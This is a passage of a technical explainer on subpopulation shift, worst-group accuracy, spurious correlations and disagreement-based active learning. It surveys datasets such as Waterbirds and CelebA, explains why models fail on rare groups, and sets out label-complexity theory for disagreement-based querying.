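# Robustness to subpopulation shift through active learning that targets disagreement between models

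## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the labelling loop

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of bird or comments into toxic and harmless. It can be accurate on average and still fail on kinds of example that were rare in its training data, so its accuracy falls if those kinds are more common where people use the model. Researchers call such a change in how common each kind of example is *subpopulation shift*. One way to prepare a model for it is active learning, in which the learning algorithm picks unlabelled examples for a person to label. Disagreement-based active learning trains two or more models and requests labels for the examples on which their predictions differ, because these are often the rare cases where the intended rule and a shortcut give different answers.

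### Groups and subpopulation shift

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background predicts the answer well even though it has no bearing on what the bird is.

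A *group*, or subpopulation, is the set of examples that share a class and an attribute. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, which make four groups: landbirds on land (3,498 training images), landbirds on water (184), waterbirds on land (56) and waterbirds on water (1,057). A *group label* is an annotation of the attribute, which in Waterbirds is the background. Many datasets have a class label for every example but no group labels.

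The bird's shape and plumage are *core features*, which determine the correct label in every group. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is used. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, which are rare in training and have backgrounds that suggest the wrong label.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution (the source) and the distribution in use (the target) as two mixtures of the same groups:

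$$P_{\text{source}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{target}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the group's shares before and after the shift. The shares in each mixture add up to 1. In the order given above, the Waterbirds training shares are 0.730, 0.038, 0.012 and 0.220. The test set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds, so its shares are roughly 0.39, 0.39, 0.11 and 0.11.

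Subpopulation shift changes only each group's share of the data. Waterbirds on land, for example, look the same after the shift but become more common. A new camera, or a species missing from the training set, would change $P_g$ itself and so falls outside the definition. In the most extreme case, the minority groups have a training share of zero, so the spurious feature always matches the label. This is called *complete correlation*, and the training data then contain no evidence about which feature is the right one.

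### Average and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ labelled examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$ gets further from the label $y_i$. Every example has the same weight, so each group's weight is proportional to its size, and the same is true in average accuracy. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly, or 95.0%, but misclassify every image in both minority groups.

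*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which for the background rule is zero. There is a reason to prefer this measure beyond concern for the group in question. Nobody knows the target shares $\beta_g$ in advance, so a cautious designer wants a model that holds up under any of them. The expected loss on the target is a weighted mean of the group losses $R_g$, and a weighted mean is at its highest when all the weight sits on the largest term. Preparing for the worst possible mixture therefore comes to the same thing as minimising the loss on the worst group:

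$$\min_f \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on general photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds using the standard method. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) reports a similar gap for models trained on a random tenth or less of Waterbirds, which averaged 95.3% with 40.5% in the worst group. When the labelled examples were instead selected to balance the groups, worst-group accuracy was 48 points higher, at 88.6%, and the average was almost unchanged, at 95.6%.

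Both measures need care. The groups have different shares in the Waterbirds test set than in the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its training share. Without this weighting, the background rule would score 50% instead of 95% on a test set with four equal groups. Worst-group accuracy often rests on few examples. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, and the same researchers report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% on it, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A gap of two or three points on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

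The best-known way to raise worst-group accuracy directly is *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). It gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each example's effect by its group's weight. With enough regularisation, meaning penalties or early stopping that keep the network from fitting every training example perfectly, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training tuned in a similar way. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The method needs a group label for every training example, and these labels are expensive, or unavailable if nobody has identified the groups beforehand. This is a reason to look for a small number of examples whose labels would provide most of the improvement.

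### The labelling loop

Pool-based active learning is the standard procedure for such a search. In the notation of Ng, Sharmanska and colleagues, in *Disagreement-based Active Learning for Robustness Against Subpopulation Shifts*, it runs as follows:

1. The learner starts with a *seed set* $L_0$ of labelled examples and a *pool* $U$ of unlabelled ones.
2. In round $t$ it trains a model on the current labelled set $L_t$.
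3. A *selection rule* gives every example in the pool a score.
4. The learner *queries* an annotator for the labels of the $k$ examples with the highest scores, a batch $H_t$.
5. The batch leaves the pool and joins the labelled set, so that $L_{t+1} = L_t \cup H_t$.
6. The learner retrains and repeats the round until it has spent its labelling budget.

Experiments usually simulate the annotator: the researchers hide the labels of an existing dataset and reveal them on request.

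Seed sets and query batches vary a good deal in size. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) starts from 4,500 labelled examples and queries 100 at a time until it reaches 5,000. After these five rounds, the queried examples are a tenth of the labelled data. Ng and colleagues start their CelebA experiments from 100 labelled images and query ten at a time, up to about 800, so the queried examples soon outnumber the seed set. The same selection rule could look strong in one setup and weak in the other. Ng and colleagues also reset the network's parameters before each round of training, so that a model trained on the early, skewed data does not influence later ones.

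In most versions of the loop, the annotator supplies only the class label, but in the method of Ng and colleagues the annotator also supplies the group label, which makes each query more informative and more expensive.

The seed set can acquire a spurious correlation because it is a random draw from a pool that already has the correlation, or because the collection process was biased. For example, a hospital's existing records may cover almost exclusively one demographic group, and starting again may be too expensive. If the pool is skewed, random querying corrects the imbalance slowly. From a pool with the Waterbirds training shares, 100 random queries would bring in five minority images on average, of which about one would show a waterbird on land.

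### Disagreement between two models

Suppose one model has learned to classify images by the background and another by the bird. Both predict "waterbird" for a gull over the ocean. For a mallard in a bamboo forest, the background model predicts "landbird" and the bird model predicts "waterbird". This difference between models' predictions on the same example is called *disagreement*, and the *region of disagreement* is the set of inputs on which at least two candidate models make different predictions.

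For these two models, the region consists of exactly the two minority groups. If the pool had the same makeup as the Waterbirds training set, 240 of its 4,795 images would be in the region. Waterbirds on land would make up 1.2% of the pool but 23% of those 240, so a learner that queried only inside the region would find them about twenty times as often as one that queried at random. It would need no group labels to do this, because the comparison uses only the two models' outputs.

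In practice, disagreement is a matter of degree. A classifier normally gives a probability for each class. Two models that assign the waterbird class probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 disagree more than two that assign it 0.45 and 0.55, although the predicted class differs in both cases. Ng and colleagues score each example by the distance between the two models' outputs. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

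The example is simpler than any real case. Nobody has the bird model at the start, and it is hard to train one with so few minority images in the seed set. Real models also disagree on blurred photographs and wrongly labelled birds, and these disagreements have little to do with backgrounds. The success of these methods depends on how they obtain a second model whose disagreements with the first correspond to the groups.

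### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature. The counts for the first four in the table come from LaBonte and colleagues, and the share for Coloured MNIST follows from its original settings.

| Dataset | Class to predict | Spurious feature | Rarest training group | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Waterbirds on land (56) | 1.2% |
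| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | Blond men (1,387) | 0.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | Toxic, no identity mentioned (12,731) | 4.7% |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | Entailment with negation (1,521) | 0.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour of the digit | Either class in the "wrong" colour | About 7.5% each |

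Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests, with 95% of each class on the matching background. CelebA consists of unaltered portraits. In its training set, 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women, so being male predicts hair colour much better than being female does. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "never" or "nothing", so 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

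In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the link is much weaker. About 16% of the comments that mention an identity (a gender, a religion, a race or being LGBT) are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. The rarest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, but LaBonte and colleagues find that ordinary training gives the lowest accuracy on toxic comments that do mention one, which make up 6.6% of the data.

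*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Coloured MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in red or green. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. In the settings from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the colour disagrees with the label in 20% of one training set, 10% of another of equal size, and 90% of the test set. Colour is therefore a better guide than the digit in training, where it is right 85% of the time, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test set. Ng and colleagues use a version without the label noise and choose the share of each minority group, which is 2% in their main experiments.

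Scores on CelebA and CivilComments are not comparable across papers, because the groups differ. Ng and colleagues have their CelebA models predict whether a person is smiling rather than blond, and they remove examples from two of the four groups so that smiling correlates with gender. For CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues merge all the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups. Yang and colleagues keep eight identities separate, and their smallest group has 1,003 comments, or 0.7% of their training set. Chew and Wang alter the data so that toxicity matches the mention of an identity in 95% of comments and half of the comments are toxic.

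Even Waterbirds varies between papers. Chew and Wang rebuild it with 4,500 images in each majority group and 236 in each minority group, which doubles the share of waterbirds on land to 2.5%. They also report accuracy over all the minority examples together, which can be higher than worst-group accuracy when the model is more accurate on one minority group than the other.

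## Why models fail on rare groups

Models fail on rare groups partly because ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which those groups contribute little. But a model that classified every example correctly would have the lowest average loss. Training often fails to find that model because networks tend to learn the simplest of several rules that fit the labelled data about equally well, and because a large network can memorise the few examples that contradict the rule.

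### Little weight in the average

A rule that classifies Waterbirds images by background alone is right on about 95% of the training set but wrong on every minority-group image. A rule that ignores the background and identifies the bird correctly 94% of the time in every group raises worst-group accuracy from zero to 94%. Its average accuracy is a point lower, however, so choosing the rule with the highest average would select the background rule. Classifying all 56 waterbirds on land correctly would add only 1.2 points to the average, and a 1.6-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land would cancel that gain.

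Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove that a stronger spurious correlation cannot help the minority relative to the majority. They consider a spurious feature with two values and write $\rho$ for the share of training examples in which it matches the label. If $R_1$ is the expected loss, or *risk*, on the matching examples and $R_2$ the risk on the rest, ordinary training looks for

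$$\min_f \; \rho R_1(f) + (1-\rho) R_2(f)$$

As $\rho$ rises from one half towards 1, errors on the matching examples count for more and errors on the rest count for less. The difference $R_2 - R_1$ for the best model therefore never shrinks. It stays at zero if some available model has no loss on any example, since that model is best at every $\rho$ below 1. The small weight of rare groups thus does harm when no such model is available or when training does not find it.

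Sometimes the model with the best average performance has to use the spurious feature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on data of the same kind. Coloured MNIST with noisy labels has the same structure, since colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the test data come from the training distribution.

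### Several rules fit, and networks learn the simplest

In many image tasks, the picture contains enough information to give the right answer, so there is no structural conflict. D'Amour and colleagues attribute failures in such tasks to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. In every application, they found models that matched on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of specific behaviour, whereas a structural conflict would have given all of them the same defect.

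In the extreme case, bird type and background are completely correlated, and the bird rule and the background rule both classify every training image correctly. But 240 images in the standard Waterbirds data contradict the background rule, so something else must explain why the trained model still ends up so close to that rule.

One possible cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to produce simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. In one of the paper's datasets, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digits are much simpler to tell apart.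 To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. With random digits, a score of how well the network separated the classes fell to 0.5, chance level. With random vehicles it stayed at 1.0, so the vehicles had no effect on the answers.

The bias toward the simple feature persisted even when that feature was less accurate. In one synthetic dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy under the default noise setting and every complex feature allowed 100%, yet the networks relied on the simple feature alone. The background in Waterbirds is also right 95% of the time, but Shah and colleagues designed their data to separate simple from complex features sharply, and they only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Networks trained on Waterbirds do use the bird to some extent, since the background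 rule alone would give zero accuracy in the minority groups and theirs is well above that. This fits the view that networks learn the core features but give them too little weight.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simplified model to derive how the imbalance starts. Early in training, the core and spurious features push the model's output towards the same class on majority examples and towards opposite classes on minority examples. If the spurious feature has the stronger effect, the loss on the majority falls at once, while the loss on the minority rises above that of a 50/50 prediction.

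Two ordinary models may well disagree on the minority groups if underspecification leads different random seeds to produce different rules. But if simplicity bias leads almost every run to the same simple feature, both models will make the same mistakes there. On the datasets of Shah and colleagues, combining the predictions of several separately trained networks in an ensemble did not remove this bias.

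### Large networks memorise the exceptions

A network that relies on the background still has a high loss on the 240 minority images, so further training might be expected to correct this reliance. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to find out when it does. Each example has a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature, so the model learns it faster. In one version of the data, each example also has its own random values, which are unrelated to its class.

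Without these random values, the model learned the spurious feature first. Once only the minority examples had a high loss, it shifted to the core feature and classified new minority examples correctly. With the random values, the model used them to fit each minority training example individually. The training loss reached zero, so training no longer pushed the model towards the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples. The researchers also prove a version of this for linear models with very weak regularisation. The model fits every training example in both cases, but with enough random values and a strong enough spurious feature, the probability that its prediction for a new example follows the spurious feature approaches 1 as the training set grows.

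Real data shows signs of the same sequence. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) measured the gradient, the signal that changes a network's weights, while training a classifier on CivilComments. The gradient from majority examples soon vanished. The gradient from toxic comments about Black people, the minority group in this experiment, started high but eventually decayed as well.

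Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested the effect of memorisation separately from the effect of rare groups' small weight in the loss. They weighted every example by the inverse of its group's share, so that all groups counted equally, and then varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. Worst-group test error reached more than 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, where they trained a simple classifier on fixed image features, worst-group test error was 26.6% for a small classifier and at least 42.4% for those that fitted the training set perfectly. Average error fell as the models grew. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every model size, so using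 a smaller model is not enough by itself.

Their explanation is that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising the fewest examples. On Waterbirds, a network that uses the background has 240 images left to memorise, while one that used a bird rule with 90% accuracy would have about 480. Simulations support this account, since larger models no longer did worse on the minority when the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the spurious feature with noise. For large models, discarding majority examples until the groups were balanced also worked much better than weighting, even though it left less than 5% of the data.

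The evidence from inside trained networks is less clear. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. In the two minority groups, accuracy fell from 47.8% on training images to 35.7% on test images for landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% for waterbirds on land. In the majority groups, training and test accuracy differed by at most 1.4 points. Switching off up to three of the network's channels, the units that each detect one pattern, changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 points in a minority group but by no more than 2.2 points in a majority group. Test accuracy in the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these channels store individual training images.

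*FairDropout* (2025) similarly found that fewer neurons need to be switched off to change the prediction for a minority example than for other examples. But in the Waterbirds experiment, 12.0 points amount to only 22 landbirds on water, and 2.2 points in a majority group amount to at least 22 images. The network also misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in its training data, so memorisation cannot fully explain its errors on that group.

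Memorisation matters for active learning because the examples that a learner queries are also few. Chew and Wang warn that a large network may memorise the labels of these examples without changing the rule it has learned, or that the much larger seed set may dilute the examples' effect.

### The gap in older and newer models

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported the following test accuracies for ordinary training, using ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and BERT, a 2018 language model, for the two text datasets.

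| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 72.4% | 17.8 |
| CelebA | 94.4% | 44.1% | 50.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0% | 63.8% | 28.2 |
| MultiNLI | 81.8% | 67.4% | 14.4 |

The worst-group figure for CivilComments is a rough estimate because it has a standard deviation of 6.2 points over three runs. The Waterbirds average is lower than the 97.3% from 2019, probably because it doesn't weight each group by its share of the training data.

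Newer pretrained models have narrowed the gap on Waterbirds considerably. *$A^2$* (2026) gives results for DINOv2, a family of image models that learn from unlabelled pictures. The smallest version, with 21 million parameters, had a worst-group accuracy of 72.7%, much the same as ResNet-50. Larger versions reached 84.0%, 89.3% and 92.8%. The largest has 1.1 billion parameters and an average accuracy of 97.8%. Some of this progress is easy on Waterbirds because the birds tend to be in the middle of the picture. Cropping to the centre raised the smallest model's worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%.

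Other results from 2025 and 2026 are less encouraging:

- *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) fine-tuned a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. On Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation, its average accuracy was 87.5% and its worst-group accuracy 73.9%. Under complete correlation these fell to 63.1% and 18.7%.
- In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% on Waterbirds and CelebA, with four pretrained models that included CLIP and DINOv2.
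- *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* found no improvement on its image tasks from ResNet-50 to the much deeper ResNet-152.
- *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from tests on CelebA and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object are spurious features.

The problem extends beyond images and text. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN-3, a 2026 model pretrained to make predictions from tables. Across five benchmarks, its accuracy was 73.8% averaged over the groups and 47.9% in the worst group. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an AI agent learned to choose between searching the web and running code. The factual questions in its training, which usually needed a search, came with a particular formatting cue. When the researchers added that cue to a maths question, the agent searched the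 web instead of running code.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

The datasets differ in what makes their rare groups difficult. Yang and colleagues describe an input by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a class $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

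The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same after the shift. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. A skew in either of the last two can mislead a model, which gives four basic types of shift:

| Type | What is skewed in the training data | Examples in their benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one class far more than it will in use | Waterbirds, CelebA |
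| Attribute imbalance | Some values of the attribute are rare | MultiNLI, CivilComments |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rare | CelebA, CivilComments |
| Attribute generalisation | Some values of the attribute are missing | Living17 |

Waterbirds combines the first three types, and its counts show their combined effect. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, 56 have a land background, compared with 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds. A land background is therefore 19 times as common among landbirds, which are also 3.3 times as numerous. If the background is independent of the bird's appearance within each class, the odds against "waterbird" for a picture with a land background are 62 to 1 before the bird's appearance is considered. For a landbird on water, the odds against the right answer are only 5.7 to 1, because landbirds are more numerous. Sagawa and colleagues found the highest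 error among waterbirds on land in their large models, but the network of You and colleagues did worse on landbirds on water, so the counts alone do not determine which group has the highest error.

To check the role of class imbalance, LaBonte and colleagues repeated ordinary training with equal numbers of examples from each class in an average batch. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.1% to 66.3% on CelebA, but only from 72.4% to 72.6% on Waterbirds. Much of the gap on CelebA therefore comes from the overall rarity of blond hair, so a method can improve the score there without addressing the link between hair colour and gender.

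Attribute generalisation is a borderline case of subpopulation shift, because the model has never seen the attribute values it is tested on. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) introduced Living17 in *BREEDS*. They trained models on some kinds of an animal or object and tested them on others, as if a model learned "dog" from poodles and terriers and then had to recognise Dalmatians. The models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people's accuracy on a simplified version of the task fell little. Active learning can supply the missing kinds only if the pool contains them.

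Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets: six of images, two of general text and four of medical records or X-rays. After training more than 10,000 models, they concluded that existing algorithms improve accuracy on rare groups under some of these types of shift but not others. A good result on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a dataset with a different main problem, such as a rare attribute.

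They also found that many algorithms depend on group labels in the validation data, which researchers use to choose among trained models. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels. However, raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures such as worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

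### How much a shift raises the risk

A model with unequal group risks does not always get worse after a shift. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues gave an exact expression for the change in the overall risk $R$ of a fixed model:

$$R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{source}} = d \,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, A$$

Here $d$ is the total share that moves from some groups to others, which equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest group risks. The factor $A$ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the shift increases the weight on higher-risk groups, so the change cannot exceed $d\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$.

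With two groups, $A$ is 1 or −1, depending on which group grows. Suppose a model misclassifies 3% of the majority and 43% of the minority, and the minority's share rises from 5% to 50%. The overall error rises by 0.45 × 40 = 18 points, from 5% to 23%. If the minority's share rises only to 15%, the increase is 0.10 × 40 = 4 points.

With more groups, part of the change can cancel out. In Waterbirds, the minority groups' combined share is 45 percentage points higher in the test set than in the training set. The network of You and colleagues has test errors ranging from 3.0% to 64.3% across the groups, so the bound is 0.45 × 61.3 = 27.6 points. Its overall error is 6.0% when the group errors are weighted by the training shares and 31.4% when they are weighted by the test shares. The difference of 25.4 points gives $A$ = 0.92, which is below 1 because the second minority group has a lower error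 than the first.

New labels cannot affect how the groups' shares change after training, but they can reduce the difference in risk between the groups. In the two-group example, lowering the minority's error from 43% to 23% would cut the increase in overall error from 18 points to 9.

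## Disagreement as a rule for choosing what to label

Researchers were using disagreement to choose which inputs to label by the early 1990s, long before anyone applied it to rare groups. They wanted to reach a given overall accuracy with fewer labels. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trained a committee of models on the same labelled data and requested a label for an input that half of them classified as positive and half as negative. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) requested labels only for inputs whose class the existing labels did not determine.

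Both methods rest on the *version space* $V$, the set of all candidate classifiers that fit every label so far. The region of disagreement follows from it:

$$\text{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \neq h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\}$$

Labeling a point on which the remaining candidates disagree rules out at least one of them. If one of the candidates is the correct rule, labeling a point on which they all agree rules out none, because the label must match the class they all predict.

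### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every input above some unknown threshold is positive. If the learner knows that 0.2 is negative and 0.6 is positive, it can infer that the threshold lies between them. Labeling 0.75 would add nothing, because it must be positive, but labeling 0.4 would halve the interval.

Random examples fall into the interval less and less often as it shrinks. Seung and colleagues calculate that after $P$ random labels the average error is $\frac{2}{3(P+2)}$, if the learner picks its threshold at random from the interval. Querying the midpoint every time reduces the error to $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^P$. Cohn and colleagues' rule falls between the two. It labels a random example from inside the interval, which leaves two thirds of the interval on average, so the average error is $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^P$.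 These formulas give the following label counts:

| Average error | Random examples | Random examples from the region of disagreement | Midpoint of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 665 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 6,665 | 21 | 12 |

To cut the error to a tenth, random labelling needs ten times as many labels, while the disagreement rule needs about six more labels. The rule saves only labels, not search time. Once the interval covers 1% of the line, the learner must search about 100 unlabelled examples to find one inside it. Seung and colleagues point out that this search time grows in inverse proportion to the error.

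For most models, nobody can compute which query would halve the version space, so Seung and colleagues instead used a committee of models chosen at random from that space. An even split yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give, and larger committees get closer to that maximum. On the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, the method's error eventually fell exponentially with the number of queries, much faster than with random examples. With few examples per weight, however, a committee of two did hardly better than random choice. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) then proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that the error of a two-member committee falls exponentially as long as the average information from each query stays above a fixed amount.

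### Two networks that fit the same labels

Cohn and colleagues first tried to find the region of disagreement with a single neural network, by querying inputs that it scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The task was to learn a shape made of two separate triangles. In one run, the first random examples missed the second triangle, and the network confidently classified that area as negative, so ten rounds of queries all went to the edges of the first triangle. An initial labeled set that lacks a minority group can mislead a learner in the same way.

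Their solution was to train two networks that both fit the labelled data but differ as much as possible elsewhere. They gave one network extra random inputs arbitrarily labelled "negative", and the other extra inputs labelled "positive". These inputs had less effect as each network fitted the real labels better, so they mainly determined the predictions that the real labels did not. The learner then queried inputs on which the two networks differed.

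In a test on the safety of an electrical grid, the researchers started with 500 random examples and added 2,000 in a single round of such queries. The error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples. The gain is modest, far from the exponential savings in the threshold example. More frequent rounds might have helped, since on another task the error fell when the researchers split the queries into smaller, more frequent batches.

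Cohn and colleagues also describe a limit that matters more for today's networks. If a model is flexible enough, the region of disagreement can cover almost every input until the model has nearly learned the task. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the simple example of a learner that must find a rectangle in a plane and has seen only negative labels. A tiny rectangle could still surround any unlabelled point, so the region of disagreement is the whole plane except the labelled points, and each further negative label removes just one point.

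A large network can memorise individual images, so for almost any new image, some setting of its weights fits the seed set and predicts "waterbird", while another also fits it and predicts "landbird". Practical methods therefore compare a few trained models instead of the whole version space, and the choice of models strongly affects which images they query.

### The disagreement coefficient

Whether the region shrinks fast enough to save labels depends on the task. Hanneke's monograph measures this with the *disagreement coefficient*, for which the symbol $\theta$ stands in the rest of this section. Let $h^*$ be the best candidate and $B(h^*, r)$ the set of candidates whose predictions differ from those of $h^*$ on at most a share $r$ of inputs. Then

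$$\theta(r_0) = \sup_{r \ge r_0} \frac{\Pr[x \in \text{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}$$

In the threshold example, the candidates within $r$ of the best one have thresholds up to $r$ to its left or right. Together they disagree on an interval of width $2r$, so $\theta = 2$. For linear boundaries through the centre of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over its surface, $\theta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. In the rectangle example, $\theta$ takes its largest possible value, $1/r_0$, because each candidate near the best one differs from it on few inputs, but the inputs on which at least one differs cover the whole plane.

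Let $\varepsilon$ be the maximum acceptable error, and let $d$ now be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of candidates is. If one candidate is perfect, random labelling needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ labels, and the disagreement rule needs roughly $d\,\theta \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The disagreement rule therefore needs exponentially fewer labels when $\theta$ is small, but no fewer when $\theta$ is $1/\varepsilon$.

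Hanneke warns that the disagreement rule is sometimes not optimal. One reason, shown in the threshold table, is that the rule treats every input in the region of disagreement alike, although the midpoint is more informative than a point near the edge. He also writes that active learning has succeeded in many practical applications, but that the same methods brought no benefit in equally many others and sometimes did worse than random labelling.

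### When no candidate is perfect

If labels are noisy, or no candidate can solve the task exactly, discarding each candidate after its first mistake would eventually discard the best one. *Agnostic* methods don't assume that a perfect candidate exists. They keep a candidate until its error exceeds the best one's by more than chance could explain, and they query where the remaining candidates disagree. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford introduced this approach in 2006 as Agnostic Active. According to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), it was the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind proven to improve on random labelling.

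Write $\nu$ for the error of the best candidate and $\varepsilon$ for the excess error that the learner will accept on top of it. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the standard bounds are:

$$\text{random labelling: } \frac{d(\nu+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement: } d\,\theta\left(\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\nu$, both bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the second is about $\theta\nu$ times the first. If the best error is 5%, choosing labels by disagreement would take a tenth as many labels as random labelling when $\theta = 2$, but would save nothing when $\theta = 20$. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) cites several results showing that, without any assumption about the labels, active learning cannot in general do much better than random labelling.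 Later that year, Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed $\theta$ from the leading term with a new algorithm. This gives an improvement by a factor proportional to $\nu$ for every set of candidates, but the number of labels still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Scores for disagreement

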